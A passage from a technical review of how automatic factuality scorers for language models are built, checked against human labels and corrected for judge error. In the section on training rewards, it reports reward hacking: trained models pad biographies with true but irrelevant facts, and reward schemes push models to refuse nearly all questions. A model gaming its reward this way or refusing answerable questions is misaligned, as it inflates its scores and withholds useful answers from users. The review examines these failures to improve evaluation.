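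| FAITH | Correct short answers, and refusals when the model lacks the knowledge |

Four of the trained models still wrote long answers, and none of them beat the untrained model's precision by more than 0.6 points on either set. KnowRL lowered precision on biographies by 7 points. The model trained with FAITH learned to reply in a few words, which makes its scores hard to interpret.

These results don't rule out the methods, because Amatya and colleagues trained each model only once, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its original training. But when they rescored the same answers in different ways, most of the scoring changes had much larger effects than the training.

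### Wikipedia or the web

Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biography claims with the same verifier, this time against each person's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. Precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. The untrained model dropped from 35.1 to 14.0 percent. FLAME and FactGRPO, which had scored slightly below the untrained model, now scored above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

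Judging by the published averages, web results supported roughly a third of the claims that Wikipedia did not, well above the one in ten that Min and colleagues found. But their sample was small and covered little-known people. Some of the drop may also come from how the program searched Wikipedia. It split each article into 25-word passages, so it could easily miss support for a claim that combines details from different paragraphs.

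Saving web pages makes a test repeatable, but the pages may not cover new answers. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saved the full pages they found through Google while checking answers from four language models and from Reddit users. They then checked each of 22,582 claims from two other models against both the saved pages and a live Google search.

| Source of the questions | Subject model | Supported by saved pages (percent) | Supported by live search (percent) |
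|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench, a set of real user prompts | Llama 3.1 70B | 68 | 78 |
| FactBench | Qwen2.5 32B | 60 | 76 |
| Reddit | Llama 3.1 70B | 56 | 72 |
| Reddit | Qwen2.5 32B | 69 | 81 |

The saved pages lowered the scores by 10 to 16 points. With these pages, the verifier labeled many more claims "undecided" and slightly fewer "contradicted", which suggests that evidence was missing. The better model stayed ahead on both sets of questions, but Llama's lead on FactBench was 8 points with saved pages and 2 with live search.

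Another option is a large, fixed collection of web pages. *CMASS* (2026) gives the example of DeepResearchGym, which searches existing collections such as FineWeb. A fixed collection lets everyone search the same documents, but it has no evidence for facts that emerged after its creation.

The best source also depends on the subject. According to *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026), an earlier comparison found that PubMed, a database of medical research, worked best for specialized biomedical claims, while Wikipedia was better for everyday health questions.

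With web search, the number of results the scorer reads also matters. Song and colleagues had annotators judge whether each Google result supported or contradicted the claim. The first result did one or the other 36 percent of the time, the sixth to ninth between 27 and 29 percent, and the tenth 13 percent. A scorer that reads only the first five results will therefore miss some useful evidence.

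### Live search is a closed component

VeriScore has an open extractor and verifier, but the pipeline is partly closed because it gets its evidence from Google through Serper, a commercial service. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) points out that an outside system controls which pages a live search can find, how it ranks them and what the snippets contain. A laboratory therefore can't repeat an earlier search, even if it has saved the verifier.

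Live search also costs money on every run. Scoring 490 biographies with VeriScore takes about 13,500 searches, assuming one search per claim and the untrained model's average of 27.6 claims per biography. Searching a local copy of Wikipedia has no fee per query.

Switching search services can change the evidence retrieved even when accuracy stays about the same. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, gave the same AI agent 100 hard questions with each of three services. It answered 25 correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. But before the agent opened any pages, Brave's results contained the evidence for 30 questions, and the other services' results for 16 each. Brave's advantage may come partly from its longer snippets. VeriScore's verifier reads only titles, links and snippets, so a difference like this could directly affect its scores.

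A more serious problem is that, since September 2026, some automated Google searches have returned pages that look normal but contain the wrong results. Nozzle's *Poisoned Google SERPs* (2026) analyzes 29.9 million results pages and reports swapped results in 22.6 percent of them, with a peak of 43.5 percent on September 30. *Semrush confirms 'poisoned' Google results are impacting SEO tools* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that other companies have seen the same problem. SerpApi, which sells access to Google results, has seen it too. *What We’re Seeing in Google’s “Poisoned” Search Results* (Ramadhan, 2026) explains that nothing on the page reliably reveals the swap.

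These figures come from companies that sell search data, and the rate for Serper may be different. Even so, if 22.6 percent of searches returned useless results, a model with a precision of 60 percent would score about 46 percent. SerpApi monitors the problem with a set of queries whose top results are usually stable. A user of a factuality scorer could similarly include claims with well-known support in every run.

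The legal position of these services is also unsettled. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025, and its general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), accused SerpApi of getting around security measures in *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that Google lost again in November 2026 but had 21 days to amend its complaint.

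| Evidence | Coverage | Repeatable | Cost | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed copy of Wikipedia | Good for subjects with detailed articles | Yes | Local storage and search | Yes |
| Saved web pages | Good for the answers they were saved for, weaker for others | Yes | Paid searches once | If others may have the pages |
| Fixed web collection | Broad, but nothing recent | Yes | A large local index | Yes |
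| Live web search | Broadest | No | Paid searches on every run | No |

A fixed source is usually better for comparing models over several months, even though its scores are lower. Live search suits questions about recent events or subjects that Wikipedia covers poorly. Saving every search query and result keeps the evidence the same if the verifier later changes.

### True but irrelevant claims

VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, even if it doesn't answer the question. Amatya and colleagues found one biography of the singer Mindy Smith in which bare song titles counted as supported claims. In another answer, VeriScore separately counted two almost identical statements that the subject was a community leader.

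They therefore had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. The table shows precision in percent before and after this filter.

| Model | Biographies, unfiltered | Biographies, filtered | Alpaca-Fact, unfiltered | Alpaca-Fact, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 29.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 28.4 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
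| KnowRL | 28.1 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 30.1 | 62.4 | 47.1 |
| FAITH | 37.4 | 37.2 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

The filter lowered the scores of models that wrote long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. It also changed their ranking, moving FactGRPO from third to first on biographies and from first to joint last on Alpaca-Fact.

The true drops are probably smaller, because a human audit (described in the next section) found that the filter removed many relevant claims. Song and colleagues saw a similar fault in SAFE, whose relevance check discarded claims worth verifying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) uses a narrower filter, which looks for trivially true statements by checking each sentence against only the question. This would catch an answer that repeats the question, but not a true digression.

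### One answer under three counting rules

The biography of Ingrid Solvang, the invented botanist, had seven claims, five of them supported. Suppose the subject model adds that mosses are plants, that they reproduce by spores and that many grow in damp places. A web search supports all three claims, so the answer now has eight supported claims out of ten. But the prompt was about Solvang, so a relevance filter labels the three new claims irrelevant.

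| Counting rule | Precision | F1@K with K = 5 | F1@K with K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every supported claim | 8/10 = 80 percent | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Keep irrelevant claims in the total, but don't count them as supported | 5/10 = 50 percent | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Remove irrelevant claims before counting | 5/7 = 71 percent | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The verifier's ten verdicts are the same in every row. Precision was 71 percent before the padding, so the extra claims raise the score under the first rule, lower it under the second and leave it unchanged under the third. Removing irrelevant claims is the best way to measure the accuracy of the relevant content, but keeping them in the total is better if the score should discourage padding. Amatya and colleagues appear to have kept them, since their filtered precision falls roughly in line with the number of supported claims that remain.

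A scorer that searches only Solvang's Wikipedia article would probably reject the claims about mosses, because the article is unlikely to mention spores. It would then score the answer at 50 percent even without a relevance filter. This may explain part of the 20-point drop that Amatya and colleagues saw with Wikipedia.

### How a training reward can be gamed

Counting rules matter even more when developers use the score as a training reward, because the model learns whatever behavior raises the score. If the reward is precision alone, a model can score well by making a single safe claim.

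*Learning to Reason for Factuality* proposes a reward with three parts:

Reward = S / (N + 1) + a × log(1 + S) + b × J

S is the number of supported claims and N is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b control how much detail and relevance count. Adding 1 to N avoids division by zero but also favors longer answers. If every claim is supported, S/(N + 1) is 0.5 for one claim and about 0.95 for 20.

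Without the relevance part, a model can collect supported claims by changing the subject. In an early experiment, the model was asked about Leon Wildes. It called him an immigration attorney, stated that it had few details, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The next table shows the effect of different rewards, averaged over six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

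| Parts of the reward | Precision (percent) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

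Rewarding precision and detail produced the model with the highest precision but the least preferred answers. Someone who looked only at precision and the number of supported claims would have chosen it over the untrained model, even though its answers were less useful. Adding relevance to the reward fixed this problem, unless detail had a high weight.

Amatya and colleagues saw similar digressions in a model trained without the relevance part of the reward. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information on him and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factuality part of the reward.

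However, their short training run doesn't show that the reward made digressions more common. In biographies, the relevance filter removed an average of 1.1 supported claims from FactGRPO's answers and 1.4 from the untrained model's. On Alpaca-Fact, it removed 4.4 from FactGRPO's answers and 4.0 from the untrained model's.

### Refusals and empty answers

Precision is undefined for an answer with no claims, because the formula would divide by zero. Amatya and colleagues scored such answers as 0, which gave FAITH a precision of 0.101 on Alpaca-Fact. When they left the empty answers out, its precision rose to 0.781. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of FAITH's answers that contained any claims, about 13 percent. On biographies, FAITH had the highest precision of any model, but it averaged 0.6 claims per answer and its F1@K was only 0.04.

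Leaving refusals out of the accuracy calculation can make a model look better when it has become less useful. KnowRL's developers measured accuracy on short questions this way. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released model the same way, training had raised its accuracy from 2.0 to 5.7 percent. But correct answers had fallen from nine to two out of 500 questions, because the model now refused 93 percent of them instead of 10 percent.

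The rewards can encourage this behavior. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt averages 3p − 1 points, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. Four of Amatya and colleagues' early training runs ended with the model refusing at least 97 percent of the time, although a run that followed the published recipe did not.

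A scorer should count refusals separately from answers in which the extractor found no claims. A refusal can be the right response to an obscure question. An empty list may mean that the answer was too short or contained only advice, or that the extractor failed.

### The choice of K

Because VeriScore's K is a median over all the models' answers, a model's F1@K depends on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with the values of K from five different groups of models:

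| Models used to set K | K | Untrained model's F1@K | FactGRPO's F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve, including five versions of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 |
| Ten | 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
| Nine | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 |
| Six | 23 | 0.357 | 0.382 |
| One | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 |

The untrained model's score varies by 0.11, about four times FactGRPO's lead over it at K = 20. The order of the models on biographies is the same for all five values of K, but the choice of K can still affect whether a lead is statistically significant. In the main results, FactGRPO had a small, significant lead on biographies after relevance filtering. When Amatya and colleagues added FactGRPO's latest version to the group that determined K, the median rose from 20 to 23 and the lead was no longer significant.

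*Only Say What You Know* instead defines K as the number of correct claims expected in a given domain. Counting only correct claims would usually give a lower K, and therefore higher scores for the same answers. In either case, using one K for a whole data set means that answers to simple questions need as many claims as answers to complex ones. For VeriFact, Liu and colleagues measured how many facts from a reference list each answer covered. For the FactBench questions, they built the lists from supported claims in four models' answers, with an average of about 71 facts from each answer. The lists adapt to each question but miss anything that all four models left out.

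A simpler precaution is to fix K before scoring any models and publish the numbers of supported and extracted claims for each answer. Others can then recalculate F1@K with a different K.

### Repeated runs

Even with the same rules, two runs rarely produce the same result. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, the extractor returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. They also scored one model's answers to 64 prompts twice with SAFE, and the model's F1@100 differed by 1.5 points between runs. A difference of a point or two between models scored on different days therefore means little. It is safer to score both models on the same prompts in the same session and compare their results prompt by prompt.

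The prompts need to be identical, too. Amatya and colleagues used a version of the LongFact prompts regenerated in 2026, and the same model's scores differed by about 19 points from its scores on the 2024 version.

### What to report with a score

Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting scores that take relevance into account, together with claim counts and refusal rates. To make a score possible to interpret and repeat, a report must state:

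- the knowledge source and its date, or for live search, the service, its settings and the dates of the searches
- how many results or passages the verifier received for each claim, and whether they were snippets or full pages
- which statements the extractor takes, and what happens to repeated and irrelevant claims
- whether inconclusive claims count as unsupported
- how many answers were refusals, how many others had no claims, and how both affect the average
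- the average numbers of extracted and supported claims per answer
- the exact formula, including any penalty for short answers, and whether the average is over answers or over claims
- the value of K and the answers used to set it
- the version of the prompts and any prompts left out
- the number of scoring runs and how much the results varied between them

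## Checking a scorer against human labels

When researchers report that a scorer agrees with people, they may mean that it gives similar average scores, ranks models in the same order, or labels individual claims the same way. A scorer can match human averages and rankings while mislabeling many claims.

### When errors cancel out

Suppose human annotators label 100 claims and find 60 of them supported. A verifier wrongly rejects 15 of those 60 and wrongly accepts 15 of the other 40.

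| Human label | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Unsupported | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The verifier accepts 60 claims, so the machine score is 60 percent, exactly the same as the human score. But only 70 of its verdicts are right. The usual measures of agreement are:

Accuracy = (45 + 25) / 100 = 70 percent

Balanced accuracy = (45/60 + 25/40) / 2 = 68.8 percent

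Cohen's kappa = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.38

The 0.52 in the last formula is the agreement expected by chance. If the annotators and the verifier each accepted 60 percent of the claims at random, they would both accept 36 percent and both reject 16 percent, for a total agreement of 52 percent. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at the chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

The errors cancel only because of the mix of supported and unsupported claims. Suppose the same verifier checks 100 claims from a weaker model, of which 20 are supported. With the same error rates, it accepts 15 of the 20 supported claims and 30 of the 80 unsupported ones. The machine score is 45 percent, which is 25 points too high. The verifier still ranks the two models correctly, but it shows a gap of 15 points instead of 40.

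If a verifier's error rates are the same for every model, its balanced accuracy determines how much it shrinks such gaps:

Machine gap = human gap × (2 × balanced accuracy − 1)

The best verifiers on LLM-AggreFact have a balanced accuracy of about 78 percent. At that accuracy, a true ten-point gap between two models would be measured as 5.6 points. The verifiers tested for OpenFActScore also understated the differences between models. If a verifier accepts unsupported claims more often in one model's style of writing than in another's, the ranking can change too.

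### Agreement by chance

Raw agreement can look high even when it is hardly better than chance. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) compared OpenFActScore's verdicts with human labels claim by claim, a test that Lage and Ostermann did not report. They sampled 958 claims about scientific topics from the answers of two closed models. Two annotators in each of five fields, all with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject, judged whether the evidence supported the claims.

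| Comparison | Same label (percent) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFActScore and annotators | 61 | 0.05 |
| VeriScore and annotators | 69 | 0.27 |
| Annotators with each other | 72 | 0.30 |

OpenFActScore's verdicts agreed with the human labels 61 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.05. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would give about 59 percent agreement, so the verdicts carried almost no information about the human labels.

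This result is a reason for caution when using OpenFActScore on scientific text, but it doesn't isolate errors made by the verifier. The annotators relied mainly on the web search snippets that VeriScore had retrieved, while OpenFActScore searched a survey article on the topic. An annotator could therefore accept a claim because of evidence that OpenFActScore never received. Abu Ahmad and colleagues also note that sharing evidence with the annotators may have favored VeriScore. They used VeriScore's extractor for both scorers, so the result doesn't cover the claims that Olmo would have extracted.

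Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on how common each label is. Suppose a verifier makes five errors in each direction on 100 claims. Its accuracy is 90 percent however many claims are supported, but its kappa is 0.80 if 50 are supported and 0.44 if 90 are. The lower kappa reflects a real problem, since the verifier accepts half of the ten unsupported claims. Still, kappas from data sets with different mixes of labels aren't directly comparable. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and analyzing the pattern of disagreements. The simplest way to show the pattern is to publish the full table of counts, from which readers can calculate any of these measures.

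### How often people agree with each other

Two annotators agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the claims in FActScore's biographies, but agreement between people is often lower elsewhere.

Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore's labels on 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models they compared. Two of the researchers labeled the claims independently, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. For each claim, they saw the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten web search results. For biographies, they also saw up to ten passages from the person's Wikipedia article and judged separately whether the passages supported the claim.

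| Evidence | Scorer and first annotator | Scorer and second annotator | Two annotators | Scorer and consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 79.7 | 75.1 | 77.8 | 84.2 |
| Wikipedia | 79.2 | 67.7 | 82.1 | 77.5 |

(All figures are percentages of claims with the same label.)

With web evidence, VeriScore matched the annotators' consensus on 84 percent of the claims (kappa 0.65), while the annotators matched each other on 78 percent (kappa 0.50). The consensus covers only the 203 claims on which the annotators agreed, out of 261 that both had labeled. The other 58 were probably the hardest, so the higher figure doesn't show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person.

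A fair comparison puts those 58 claims back. There are only two labels, so on each disputed claim VeriScore must agree with one annotator and disagree with the other. Its average agreement with a single annotator is therefore:

(203 × 0.842 + 58 × 0.5) / 261 = 76.6 percent

VeriScore agreed with a human annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, at a rate about one percentage point below their 77.8 percent.

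The same calculation for Wikipedia gives 72.5 percent, almost ten points below the agreement between annotators. The verifier was the same in both cases, so it can match human performance with one source of evidence and fall short with another.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, study a method that deletes doubtful claims from an answer. They used GPT-5-nano, a small closed model, to label which claims were true. To check the labels, two graduate students judged 200 randomly chosen claims from biographies. GPT-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5 percent of the claims and with the other on 77 percent, while the students agreed with each other on 73 percent.

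These figures are lower than VeriScore's 84 percent only because they measure something different. On the claims where the students agreed, GPT-5-nano must have matched them about 87 percent of the time. Its lead over the students is too small to show that it is better than a person, since a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about six points either way. Chen and colleagues give neither kappa nor the number of claims with each label. If three-quarters of the claims were true, a program that always answered "true" would have agreed with the students about as often.

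### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Researchers often treat the level of agreement between people as the upper limit on a machine's performance. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) states this as a hypothesis about programs that classify tweets. *SemClinBr*, a paper on annotating clinical notes, quotes other researchers who hold that human agreement shows how hard a task is but doesn't limit how well a machine can do it.

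A simple calculation supports the second view. Suppose two people each label 85 percent of claims correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 74.5 percent of the time. A perfect verifier would agree with each of them on 85 percent of the claims, well above the supposed ceiling of 74.5 percent.

Real annotators probably find the same claims confusing, so their mistakes aren't independent. If two annotators misread a claim in the same way, they agree with each other, and a perfect verifier disagrees with both. Agreement between annotators is therefore a good standard for deciding whether a machine could replace one of them, but it doesn't measure how often the machine or the annotators are right.

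*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposed a statistical test for deciding whether a machine can replace a human annotator, but it requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement, which makes it more practical when many annotators each label part of the data. AltRA-Test draws several human labels for each item and replaces one with the machine's label. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items and compares agreement within the all-human groups with agreement within the mixed groups. If the mixed groups agree about as well, the machine can take a person's place.

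### Errors in one direction

In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, the annotators' consensus confirmed 97 percent of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections. Evidence that the annotators could see supported about a third of the rejected claims.

Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, found the reverse pattern in a scorer for chess commentary. The scorer splits a comment on a move into claims, and GPT-5.4 checks them with a chess engine and other tools that report the state of the board. Four experienced players judged 50 of the claims. Each agreed with 83 to 94 percent of GPT-5.4's rejections but only 14 to 57 percent of its acceptances.

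The two patterns have opposite effects on a score. Suppose each scorer accepts 40 claims out of 100:

| Scorer | Supported among the 40 accepted | Supported among the 60 rejected | Score after correction (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 39 | 21 | 60 |
| Chess scorer, most favorable figures | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| Chess scorer, least favorable figures | 6 | 4 | 9 |

VeriScore's score of 40 percent would be about 20 points too low, while the chess scorer's would be at least 7 points too high. A person who rechecked only the rejected claims would find most of VeriScore's errors but few of the chess scorer's.

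These corrections are rough. VeriScore's rates come only from claims the annotators agreed on, and the published percentages imply that about 80 of those were rejections. The chess sample had only 15 accepted claims. Hebbar and colleagues also counted a human verdict of "mostly correct" as incorrect, because their scorer rejects a claim if any part of it is wrong. Some of the players' disagreement may therefore have been over small flaws.

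A separate test confirms that the chess judge misses real errors. All four players were highly confident that 29 of the claims were wrong, but the judge accepted 21 percent of them with its tools and 48 percent without.

A scorer can agree with human labels very often and still err mostly in one direction. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and a DeepSeek model labeled 70 clinical claims as fully supported, partially supported or neither, based on a quotation. The model agreed with the annotators on 91.4 and 88.6 percent of the claims, about as often as they agreed with each other (91.4 percent). But the published counts show that the model gave the less favorable label in all 14 of its disagreements with the annotators. These disagreements would lower an average score, while the annotators' disagreements with each other went both ways and would partly cancel out.

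Scorers and human annotators sometimes disagree because they apply different standards. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had a human annotator and several models judge whether sources supported 102 claims. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 that the annotator had accepted. The paper concluded that the model was applying the study's rule against overstated claims more strictly in borderline cases. Before replacing a verifier for being too strict, it is worth checking whether the annotators and the model received the same instructions.

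The relevance filter that Amatya and colleagues added to VeriScore was also too strict. Annotators agreed that 99 percent of the claims it kept were relevant, but that only 55 percent of those it removed were irrelevant. On Alpaca-Fact, the filter lowered the untrained model's precision by 12.7 points. If 55 percent of the supported claims it removed were also irrelevant, the drop should have been about 7 points.

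### Samples balanced by the judge's own labels

Researchers often choose a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims. This is a good way to find out how often each verdict is right, especially if one of them is rare. But the percentage of correct verdicts in such a sample is not the scorer's overall accuracy, which depends on how often it gives each verdict in normal use:

Overall accuracy = share accepted × accuracy of acceptances + share rejected × accuracy of rejections

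Amatya and colleagues balanced their 300 claims this way. In normal use, VeriScore accepted 43 percent of the untrained model's claims in biographies and 68 percent on Alpaca-Fact. If the rates from the audit apply to both, VeriScore's accuracy would be about 79 percent on biographies and 87 percent on Alpaca-Fact, compared with 84 percent in the audit.

Balanced accuracy needs the same correction, because the audit measures the share of VeriScore's rejections that were right, not the share of unsupported claims it rejected. For the biographies, the corrected counts suggest that VeriScore accepts about 68 percent of supported claims and rejects about 97 percent of unsupported ones.

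A sample with equal numbers of each label can even mislead about the direction of a scorer's error. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. GPT-4.1-nano checked claims from a sample of the articles against Wikipedia and gave each claim one of three labels. A person then reviewed 99 of these verdicts, 33 for each label.

| Judge's label | Share of all claims (percent) | Verdicts the reviewer confirmed (percent) |
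|---|---|---|
| Supported | 68.4 | 87.9 |
| Refuted | 1.2 | 81.8 |
| Insufficient evidence | 30.5 | 93.9 |

The reviewer counted 37 supported claims, and the judge counted 33. Saeed and Razniewski take this as a sign that the errors largely cancel out and the 68.4 percent is reliable.

A third of the sample was labeled "refuted", compared with about 1 percent of all claims, so the sample can't directly show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient overall. In the full data, "supported" is much more common, so mistakes under that label matter most. If 12.1 percent of those verdicts are wrong, the supported share falls from 68.4 to 60.1 percent. Mistakes under the other two labels could add back at most 2.1 points. The corrected figure is therefore between 60 and 62 percent, 6 to 8 points below the published one, although the judge seemed slightly too strict on the sample.

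With only 33 verdicts per label, this correction is uncertain. The published counts also conflict, since they show the reviewer confirming 27 "refuted" verdicts but give the reviewer's total for that label as 24. The reviewer also saw each verdict before judging it, which may have raised the agreement. Hiding the machine's label, as Amatya and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### Malformed claims

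Some statements that an extractor produces aren't claims, so no verifier can label them correctly. Both of Amatya and colleagues' annotators put 24 of the 300 statements in this group. The second annotator left only 11 statements without a label for web support, so they gave one to at least 13 of the 24.

Malformed statements can move a score in either direction. Suppose 8 percent of a model's extracted statements are malformed and 40 percent of the rest are supported. The score will be 45 percent if the verifier accepts all the malformed ones and 37 percent if it rejects them all. Annotators need a separate label for malformed statements so that extractor faults don't count as verifier errors.

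People also disagree about which claims are worth checking. In the study by Abu Ahmad and colleagues, annotators agreed on this for 77 percent of the scientific claims, with a kappa of only 0.29. Kappa was highest for the physical sciences and mathematics (0.43) and lowest for the arts and humanities (0.17). Agreement on whether the evidence supported a claim varied even more, from a kappa of 0.57 in the life sciences to 0.06 in the arts and humanities. With so little agreement, human labels in the arts and humanities can hardly show how good a scorer is.

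### Missing evidence

In human checks, a claim without evidence usually counts the same as a false one, as it does for the scorers. Amatya and colleagues let their annotators answer "cannot tell from evidence", then counted those answers as unsupported. Chen and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to label ambiguous claims false, but they don't report whether the student annotators followed the same rule. If the students didn't, some of their disagreements with the model may come from the instructions.

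Measuring how often a model is wrong requires separating claims that the source contradicts from claims it doesn't settle. In the *LLMpedia* data, a scorer with two labels would label about 32 percent of the claims unsupported, but Wikipedia contradicted only 1.2 percent of all claims and didn't settle the rest of the unsupported ones. Human labelers using the same two labels could agree perfectly with the scorer, and the check still wouldn't show this difference.

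The evidence that annotators see also determines what the check measures. If they see only the passages that the verifier received, their labels test the verifier alone. If they search for evidence themselves, as FActScore's annotators did, their labels also test the search step. A claim that the verifier rejects because the search missed the right passage then counts as an error, even though the verifier was right about the passages it received. Having annotators label each claim twice, first from the verifier's passages and then after their own search, shows which step needs fixing.

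## How the score changes when the judge changes

Two verifiers can check the same claims and produce very different scores. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, human annotators found almost half of the claims unsupported by the excerpts provided. Gemini 3.6 Flash came closest to the annotators' rate, but some open-weight models rejected only about 20 percent of the claims. Using one of those models as the verifier would give a factual precision of about 80 percent, compared with slightly more than 50 percent from the annotators' labels.

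### From error rates to a score

Let p be the share of claims that people would label supported, and m the share that the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts supported claims at a rate t and unsupported claims at a rate f. The accepted claims come from both groups, so the expected score is:

m = t × p + f × (1 − p)

This can be rearranged as:

m = f + (t − f) × p

The measured score rises linearly with the share of claims that are supported, from f when none are to t when all are. The slope, t − f, is the fraction of a true gap between two subject models that remains in their measured scores. It equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus 1.

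The table applies the formula to three invented verifiers and two subject models, one with 60 percent of its claims supported and one with 40.

| Verifier | t | f | Score of the better model | Score of the weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.05 | 59 | 41 | 18 |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.35 | 71 | 59 | 12 |
| Strict | 0.65 | 0.05 | 41 | 29 | 12 |

The lenient and strict verifiers have the same balanced accuracy (80 percent) and shrink the gap between models' scores equally, but their scores for the same model are 30 points apart. A weaker judge always shrinks the gap. Whether it raises or lowers the scores depends on which kind of error it makes more often.

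The direction of the error also depends on the subject model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which an imperfect judge happens to give the right score:

Break-even point = f / (f + 1 − t)

A judge's break-even point is the true score at which its own score is correct. It scores models below that point too high and models above it too low. The lenient verifier breaks even at 87.5 percent, so it overrates almost every model, while the strict one breaks even at 12.5 percent.

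Smaller gaps are also harder to tell from chance. The number of claims needed to detect a given difference grows roughly with 1/(t − f)², where t − f is the slope. With a slope of 0.6, a test needs almost three times as many claims as with a perfect verifier.

The formula also holds for scores averaged over answers if t and f are the same for every answer. It doesn't hold for F1@K, because recall stops rising once an answer has K supported claims.

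### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

p = (m − f) / (t − f)

If the lenient verifier gives a score of 71 percent, the corrected score is (0.71 − 0.35) / 0.60, or 60 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction requires t to be greater than f, meaning the judge must do better than random guessing.

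A user can estimate t and f by running the verifier on claims that people have labeled. The labeled sample can have a different share of supported claims than the new answers, but the verifier must have the same error rates on both.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty, because it divides by t − f. For a verifier that scores n claims, with rates estimated from a supported and b unsupported human-labeled claims, Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance. Its square root is the standard error:

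Standard error of p = √[m(1 − m)/n + p² × t(1 − t)/a + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/b] / (t − f)

Suppose a verifier accepts 86 percent of supported claims and 22 percent of unsupported ones. If it accepts 60 percent of 10,000 claims, the corrected score is 59 percent. If the two error rates were estimated from 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the 95 percent confidence interval is about eight points either way. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so scoring more answers would barely narrow the interval. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats claims as independent and claims from the same biography often aren't.

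### The rates behind OpenFActScore's results

Lage and Ostermann published no acceptance rates for their four verifiers, but their scores allow a rough estimate. Human annotators scored InstructGPT at 42.5 percent and PerplexityAI at 71.5 percent, while Gemma scored them at 48.8 and 67.3 percent. The line through these two points has a slope of 18.5/29.0, or 0.64. Extending it to p = 0 and p = 1 gives the acceptance rates f and t.

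The third subject model, ChatGPT, then serves as a test of the line. The last three columns show the score the line predicts for ChatGPT, the score the verifier gave it, and the corrected score.

| Verifier | t (percent) | f (percent) | Break-even point (percent) | ChatGPT, predicted | ChatGPT, measured | ChatGPT, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 85.5 | 21.7 | 60 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |
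| Llama 3.1 | 79.4 | 20.1 | 49 | 54.7 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen | 62.2 | 28.4 | 43 | 48.1 | 49.7 | 62.9 |
| Olmo | 97.4 | 44.7 | 95 | 75.4 | 78.4 | 63.9 |

The human score for ChatGPT is 58.3 percent. The four uncorrected scores range from 49.7 to 78.4 percent, a spread of almost 29 points. After correction, they are within four points of each other, but all are higher than the human score.

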